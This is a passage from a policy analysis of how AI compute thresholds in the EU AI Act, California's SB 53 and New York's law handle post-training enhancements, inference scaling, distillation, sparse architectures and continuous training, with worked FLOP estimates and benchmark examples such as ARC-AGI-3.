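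1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One survey used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate the gains from more than a dozen methods. It looked at cases in which a smaller model with a method beat a larger one without it. The ratio between the two models' training compute is then a minimum for the gain. Most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Where a method needed fine-tuning, this usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The increase in inference compute ranged from none to a hundredfold or more.

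A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well below the American threshold of 10^26. A fivefold gain leaves its training compute unchanged but makes it perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be above the threshold. Likewise, a twentyfold gain makes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold, perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

"Performs like" applies only to the tasks the method helps with. A calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, while more training makes it better at most things. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900-fold on that task but no gain on many other language tests.

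The unit is also unreliable on tests where larger models barely improve, because any method that helps at all then appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. For one mathematics model, the calculated gain was 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is also too high, because the larger model in the comparison was trained on too little data for its size. The gain was much lower when they used a different family of models. Researchers who invent a method also tend to publish results from the tests on which it does well.

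For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single figure and more on the general pattern. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which draws on their work, finds too little data to forecast how the gains will grow. Nobody knows how the methods combine either. Two methods that each give a fivefold gain probably won't give a 25-fold gain together, since both may fix the same mistakes.

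The 2023 figures don't carry over directly to current models. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools during post-training, so telling a reasoning model to think step by step should help much less than it helped GPT-3.

### What extra inference compute is worth

Drawing on earlier work by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance roughly as much as using 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check of this estimate for particular tasks. The last column of the table below shows the gain per tenfold increase in inference compute, assuming each gain is spread evenly across those increases.

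| Method and task | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute | Per tenfold increase in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, various tests | 10× | More than 9× | More than 9× |
| LATS scaffold, short programming problems | About 80× | More than 10× | More than 3.3× |
| 100 solutions and a trained checker, maths word problems | 200× | More than 26× | More than 4.1× |
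| 1,000 times more samples and example tests, AlphaCode problems | 1,000× | More than 100× | More than 4.6× |
| Majority voting, multiple-choice science questions | More than 16× | About 2.4× | About 2× or less |

The figures in four of the five rows fit Ord's range, though all four are minimums and the one for chain of thought is probably too high. Majority voting does worse, perhaps because it cannot pick out a right answer that the model seldom gives.

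*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, in which the model extends one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, in which it makes several separate attempts. In the paper's mathematical framework, the better choice depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model is. The framework also reproduces the previously observed pattern that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, the next ten points require another tenfold increase.

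Gains also tend to level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. In Ord's best-known example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. At his exchange rate, four tenfold increases in inference compute are equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more training compute. A thousandfold gain is well within that range, but only if gains continue through all four increases. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 was able to use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so developers are finding ways to postpone the plateau. The example is possible, but regulators should not expect a typical small model to match it.

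### Same weights, different scores: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs every model in the same minimal setup, called the standard harness.

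OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this setup limited its models' performance. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

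OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

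ARC Prize has since reported results from both setups. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a newer model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
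| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Turning reasoning up from low to maximum added 45 points on the standard setup but made almost no difference on the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none than on the standard setup at maximum effort. For this test, retaining earlier work mattered more than reasoning for longer. The adapted runs also cost less at every reasoning level, and they used about half as many tokens on the games that both setups solved.

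TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. That score also came from the adapted setup, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

It seems more accurate to say that the standard setup hid the model's capability than that the adapted setup raised it, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. Either way, a regulator who saw only the 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly underestimated a model already in use, and knowing its training compute would not have corrected the mistake.

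Other developers have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, against a listed score of 30.16%. Strands Agents ran the test itself, so the comparison is less rigorous than ARC Prize's. ARC Prize reported that in late 2025 a scaffold built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, at $30 a task. The best model without a scaffold at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Some of that gap may come from the difference between the models.

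Small models can benefit as well. ARC Prize announced that Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs went on to win the competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup. But competitors build their entries for this one test, so the score is weak evidence of what the same system could do elsewhere.

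### Does inference scaling undermine compute thresholds?

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued early that a training-compute threshold like the EU's might no longer capture where new capabilities come from. He expected the "pretraining frontier", his name for the most capable models that developers can build by enlarging pre-training alone, to advance more slowly as data and money ran short. More companies would then reach this frontier and compete through other methods, such as longer reasoning. The threshold might miss gains from these methods even if pre-training keeps improving.

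Caparelli Piochi calls the problem "threshold decoupling" and gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. This reasoning model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because o1 also reasons at length. If R1 needed less training compute than o1, its training was probably more efficient. The poster's more relevant evidence is that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings.

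Ord agrees that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capability, but he doesn't conclude that regulators should drop compute thresholds. Heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so he expects the most capable systems will still rely on large amounts of compute. Davidson and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. Chain-of-thought prompting helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. If every model gains from these methods and large ones gain most, a compute threshold still identifies the models most likely to be dangerous.

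A first filter only needs to rank models. But a ranking doesn't help with models below the threshold, which may become dangerous even if they never catch up with the leaders. A level of hacking skill that was worrying in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is just as worrying when a smaller model reaches it with a good scaffold.

Another reply is that the gains are uneven. Ord expects extra inference to help most with problems whose answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time or a lot of methodical reasoning. This somewhat eases concern about dangers that depend mainly on practical laboratory skill, but not about cyberattacks, which involve programming, many steps and quick feedback.

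Cost is a stronger limit, but mainly on use at scale. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more inference compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That would make it expensive for a company to replace a large workforce, but someone who wants one dangerous answer might still be able to afford it. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B normally writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question, using 10,000 times more compute takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. At the hardware prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that costs about $60. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real cost could be ten times higher, which an individual could still afford. Ord makes the same exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help in acquiring chemical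 or biological weapons.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget users can set for a single call, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Such testing would reveal gains from longer reasoning, but it could easily miss a change like the one on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose while the model used fewer tokens.

These gains are also hard for a regulator to anticipate. A developer can give notice of a large training run before it starts, but a company that had no part in training the model can release a better scaffold at any time after the model comes out, and building it may take too little compute for anyone monitoring data centres to notice.

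## Which computation does the law count?

A better scaffold or a longer chain of reasoning uses computation only after training. Computation that produces training data is harder to classify. Developers now run one model to write training text for another, or have a model attempt the same problem many times and train it on the successes. Whether this computation counts toward a threshold depends on the rule, and the European and Californian rules differ.

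### The two counting rules

The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model) as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In May 2026 the Commission's website still offered only the original version of July 2025.

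The Commission's AI Office has begun to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

Under California's law, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's law uses almost the same wording.

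| Computation | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, but training a separate reward model does not | Counts; no rule on reward models |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is not public, including discarded samples | No rule |
| Weights from an earlier model | Count, including in merged models | Count if the developer modifies an earlier model; no rule on merging |
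| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | No rule |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Do not count | No rule |
| Running the finished model for users | No rule | No rule |

The gaps in the Californian column are open to argument, because the statute lists what the total "shall include" but doesn't make clear whether the list is complete. A developer could argue that private synthetic data doesn't belong in the total, and an official could disagree. The developer first decides whether the law applies to it, so the narrower reading will probably prevail unless somebody challenges it. The California Department of Technology could propose a clearer rule in its yearly review.

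California's rule counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision.

### The Joint Research Centre's method

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) proposes three rules for how developers should count computation. It is an outside study published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. One of its four authors is Heim, who wrote the main defence of compute thresholds with Koessler.

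The first rule is to count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that produces training inputs which depend on the model's current state. The second part matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since the model has to generate its attempts before the developer can train it on them.

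The second rule is to estimate the total once from hardware records and once from the number of parameters and tokens, then take the geometric mean. For 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the parameter method gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the European threshold.

The Commission did not adopt this rule. It lets developers choose either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose training took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

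Under the third rule, developers don't have to track minor techniques in detail if those techniques together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for the figures. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the measurement error that remains after averaging.

The Commission also departed from the study on synthetic data and combined models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, treating such data like text written by people. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports including it, and the Commission followed the recital. For a model assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the study's default method counts only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts the training of all the weights that go into the combination, giving 10^26 FLOP. The study's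 figure probably reflects the combined model's capability better, since combining models brings diminishing returns. However, the Commission's rule is harder to game, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any such count has limits. Hardware records can't capture computation on machines the developer doesn't control, such as those running another company's model that it reaches over the internet. More fundamentally, they think that reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and self-play have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they note that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

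They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Anthropic's disclosure makes this check less useful, because an efficient developer would look the same as one that had left some compute out of its report.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

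If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for that class. It has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

The Commission chose a relative test because fine-tuning on a given amount of text takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed FLOP threshold would cover a modification of a large model but not the same modification of a small one. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example above, a modifier who did not know the total would become a provider after using a third as much computation as one who did.

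The test measures the amount of extra training, which can be a poor guide to what the model learned. One stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned language model, taught it which answers people prefer. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. In another of their examples, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% of the compute used in its original training.

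| Modification of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Compute | Share of what the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Just enough to meet the one-third test | 10^25 | 100% |
| 2% of the original compute, as in the mathematics example | 6 × 10^23 | 6% |
| As much as Tülu's preference training | 5 × 10^20 | 0.005% |

At the hardware prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimates, the computation in the first row would cost about $7 million and that in the last about $350. Neither fine-tune in the lower rows taught a dangerous skill, but a company that used a similar amount of computation to add one would fall far short of meeting the test.

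The Commission answers this only indirectly. It justifies the test partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment. That works fairly well when the original provider hosts the model and controls the fine-tuning, but less well when the weights are public, because the provider can foresee a dangerous fine-tune without being able to prevent it.

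The test is also only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* makes that less likely, because it says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also say that few modifications may currently meet the test.

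The European rules also leave a gap for models trained just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not the provider under the indicative test, and the first company did not make the modified model. On a literal reading, it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

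When a developer trains its own model further, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old. The one-third test does not apply in this case. A model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP that then received two updates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would cross the threshold with the second update.

California has no equivalent test for companies that modify somebody else's model. SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts computation from the original training run, so a lightly fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. This wording fits better with counting only the person's own computation, in which case a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is almost never covered. If the inherited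 computation also counts, even a very light fine-tune could make a company a frontier developer.

New York's law has the same ambiguity. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm DWT, concludes that the law does not apply to companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

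A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had a more explicit rule. According to the California Assembly, it would have given fine-tuned versions of covered models their own compute threshold. It also defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model tools or combining it with other software, a definition that would cover most scaffolds.

### Does a teacher's training belong in the student's total?

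Distillation is difficult to account for because much of a small model's ability may come from computation used on a larger one. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best trillion, and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Writing the text takes 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

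| What the total includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Its own training and the writing of the text | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 4.6 × 10^25 |

If the text is private, the Commission would use the second figure, which puts the student just below the European threshold. That figure includes all 10 trillion tokens because the developer had to generate them all to find the best trillion. If the text is public, the Commission would use the first figure, reasoning that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. California's statute doesn't settle which of the two figures applies. The differences come only from the accounting, since the student is the same model in every case.

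The argument for the third figure is that a threshold is meant to indicate capability, and the student could not have learned what it did without the teacher. But adding the teacher's training compute would exaggerate the capability of most students. A very small model can learn only a little from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, yet its total would be higher than the teacher's. If one teacher had ten students, its training compute would be counted in full for each of them, even though the training happened only once.

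Counting the computation used to train a teacher model is also difficult in practice. A developer that trains its model on the output of another company's model usually doesn't know how much computation went into that teacher, which may have had a teacher of its own. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a student model's improvement comes from the computation behind its teacher. The Commission's compromise is to count the computation the teacher uses to generate text for the student, but not the computation used to train the teacher. This is easier to apply, though it will understate what some students can do.

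According to a client alert on JD Supra, when the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million, and defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The student model was covered because its teacher was, so no one had to add together the compute used to train each.

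The $5 million minimum would still have excluded many student models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model that needed 3% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP model, the ratio for DistilBERT, would cost about $2 million to train.

The New York State Senate's amending bill replaced that text. Cooley reports that the version signed in March 2026 has neither the cost test nor the distillation provision. Once it takes effect in January, a distilled model will be a frontier model in New York only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The law doesn't specify whether that total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's output.

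### Computation after release

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how three sets of rules treat inference: the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order and the UK's emerging voluntary code. None of them imposes a duty based on inference compute, and the definitions in California and New York don't mention it either. This finding concerns which models the rules cover. Once a model is above the European threshold, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is in use.

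Proposals for regulating inference include having cloud companies check their customers' identities, verifying which model a company is really running, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and controlling what an agent may do. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and ranks them by feasibility:

- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
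- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion.
- Requires research: important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty are in the first group. The rating shows only that the technology exists, which may be far from a working system of regulation. Ansari finds that the mechanisms work against users with limited skills when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model. Checks by cloud companies do little about models that people run on their own computers. Monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

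A separate proposal is to count inference towards a threshold, on the grounds that extra inference can partly replace training, so a total that leaves it out will understate what some models can do. But a model's total inference depends on how many people use it, and keeps growing for as long as they do. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B processed a trillion tokens a day, it would use 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and pass its own training total in about seven weeks. An identical model with few users might never reach either figure. Developers also couldn't know the total before release, which would remove one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

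Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare a maximum reasoning budget, which is a better measure because it doesn't grow with the number of users. But a scaffold can link many calls together, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can set any limit. There is also no obvious way to add this figure to a training total.

Inference during development is much easier to count because the developer controls it. Such inference includes self-play, attempts in reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The Commission already counts most of it, and California could do the same without estimating how people will use the model.

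The boundary is less clear when a developer trains a new model on customers' conversations with an earlier one. The earlier model's replies are private synthetic data, so on a literal reading of the guidelines, the computation that produced them counts towards the new model's total, even though the developer would have used it anyway to answer customers. If the total included only the computation for replies that end up in the training data, it would not grow with the number of customers.

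## When does a new architecture break the link between compute and capability?

Counting rules determine which operations belong in a model's total, but how capable a model is at a given total also depends on its architecture. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds assumes a fixed architecture, and developers keep changing theirs. A new architecture can reach the same capability with fewer operations, or do very well on one narrow task with very few. Its operations can also be hard to count, its training can continue indefinitely, and its reasoning can be unreadable to reviewers.

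### Running only part of the network

Most large language models are transformers, networks built from repeated layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, unlike a dense one, splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

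The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its mixture-of-experts design in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, the model scores how well each expert suits it, runs the highest-scoring experts, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Shared experts also process every token. Training goes badly if too many tokens go to a few experts, so after each training step DeepSeek makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

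DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, since the others do no arithmetic, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold. Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

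That eighteenfold difference exaggerates the benefit, because a dense model of that size would be more capable than V3. A better comparison is with a dense model of equal ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at about twofold, based on earlier studies. By that estimate, a dense model as capable as V3 would have taken about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so V3 would probably have stayed below the European threshold even without mixture-of-experts.

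DeepSeek reported that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier and trained with more than eleven times as much compute. If mixture-of-experts accounts for a factor of two, most of the compute gap must come from other things, such as better data and training methods.

Architecture explains even less of DeepSeek-R1's performance. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added reinforcement learning to V3's base model, so the network's design stayed the same. At its release in January 2025, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The score of an experimental version, rewarded only for correct final answers in the required format, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Epoch AI estimates that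 this stage used about a fifth as much computation as V3's pre-training.

### Where sparse models stand now

Developers have since made these models sparser, so a smaller share of the parameters runs for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, with a trillion parameters and 384 experts, compared with V3's 256. Moonshot found that adding experts lowers the loss even when compute stays fixed, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes. DeepSeek released two newer models with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table applies the rule of thumb to all four models.

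| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | FLOP if every parameter were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
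| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

V4-Pro is only 3% short of the European threshold before any post-training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them. The Commission's guidelines exclude the specialists' training but include the final model's own post-training, which would only have to make up the missing 3%. The rule of thumb also leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, which grows with the length of the text. V4-Pro may therefore be above the threshold, but DeepSeek's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

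DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro at maximum reasoning effort trails the frontier by three to six months. It also reports that V4-Flash, whose pre-training used a quarter of the compute set by the European threshold, matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests at its highest setting. V4-Flash is weaker in other areas. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it well below V4-Pro overall and found that it nearly always answered rather than abstaining when it lacked the correct answer.

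Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, came even closer to the leading models. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports a score of 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. With that many active parameters, pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above the European threshold and below the American one.

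All these models have public weights, and estimates of how far such models trail closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to prepare for. The gap was smallest around R1's release. Even the longer estimate implies that models with modest training compute reach a dangerous level of skill less than a year after frontier models do.

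Architecture also affects how much computation it takes to use a model. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so long reasoning requires a lot of computation. V4 compresses the record of earlier tokens, and in some layers uses only the most relevant parts. With a million tokens in memory, V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model used. The long reasoning and large scaffolds described earlier therefore take less computation to run, but a model's training compute total doesn't reflect this reduction.

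### Tiny models that solve one kind of puzzle

In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI. In the first two versions of this test, the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Sapient Intelligence, has two linked modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network that repeatedly revises its answer. ARC Prize tested both models on puzzles it had kept private.

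| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 40% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 16% | 1% |

The Tiny Recursive Model beat R1 on some tasks with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. If that advantage carried over to other tasks, compute thresholds would no longer be a useful way to identify capable models.

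ARC Prize tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model explained its performance and found that the two-module design mattered little: an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of it. Repeatedly revising the answer, especially during training, helped much more. Training on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, also helped much more than the two-module design.

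The training material included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. When ARC Prize trained the model on only these examples, it still scored 31% on the public test set, against 41% with the full training material. The model was mostly learning the particular puzzles it would face. It can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training, read a sentence, or write a program.

Neither network is general enough to be a foundation model under the American laws, so the compute thresholds in those laws would not apply to either one, however low they were set. The results are better evidence about ARC-AGI than about thresholds. A regulator who used a single benchmark as a trigger could mistake a puzzle-solver like these for a frontier model.

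### Operations that are hard to count

A conventional AI chip multiplies and adds numbers in step with a clock, which makes its operations easy to count. A neuromorphic chip works more like nerve tissue. Its units stay idle until enough input arrives, then send a brief pulse called a spike. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that FLOP thresholds can't be applied to such hardware because a spike doesn't correspond to any fixed number of floating-point operations.

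Their main example is NorthPole, an IBM chip. It produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100 when running a language model with 3 billion parameters. The comparison overstates NorthPole's advantage, because the H100 was handling one request at a time, which wastes much of its capacity, while the IBM system handled 28. It also measures energy, which no AI law uses as a threshold. Most importantly, it concerns running a model, not training one. The model was an ordinary transformer derived from one of IBM's existing models, so a regulator could count its training compute in the usual way.

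Some neuromorphic chips can learn, including Intel's Loihi 2, but the result Kashif and colleagues cite for Loihi 2 is for recognizing handwritten digits. They give no example of a capable general model trained on such hardware. If somebody trained one, there would be no FLOP to count toward a threshold, but for now the problem is hypothetical.

Networks with very simple weights are closer to current practice. In BitNet, a research design, each weight takes one of two values, so the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying. Erben and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the factor of 6 in the rule of thumb to about 0.16. A training run that would normally count as 10^26 FLOP would then count as 2.7 × 10^24.

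That calculation is doubtful as a count of operations because it is based on the energy each operation uses. Removing the multiplications but keeping the additions would only about halve the number of operations. The kind of operation each law counts may matter more. California counts integer operations and the EU does not, so a network trained largely in integer arithmetic could exceed California's threshold but have almost no countable compute under the EU rule.

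### Training that continues after release

A threshold works best when training has an end, because the developer then knows the total compute and can test a finished model. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes a single "training run" harder to identify, so it is unclear when a developer should notify the authorities.

Some products already come close to this. In 2025 the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, said it retrained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted or rejected, and released new versions several times a day. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning from live user feedback could become an advantage for closed laboratories, because they can see how people use their models.

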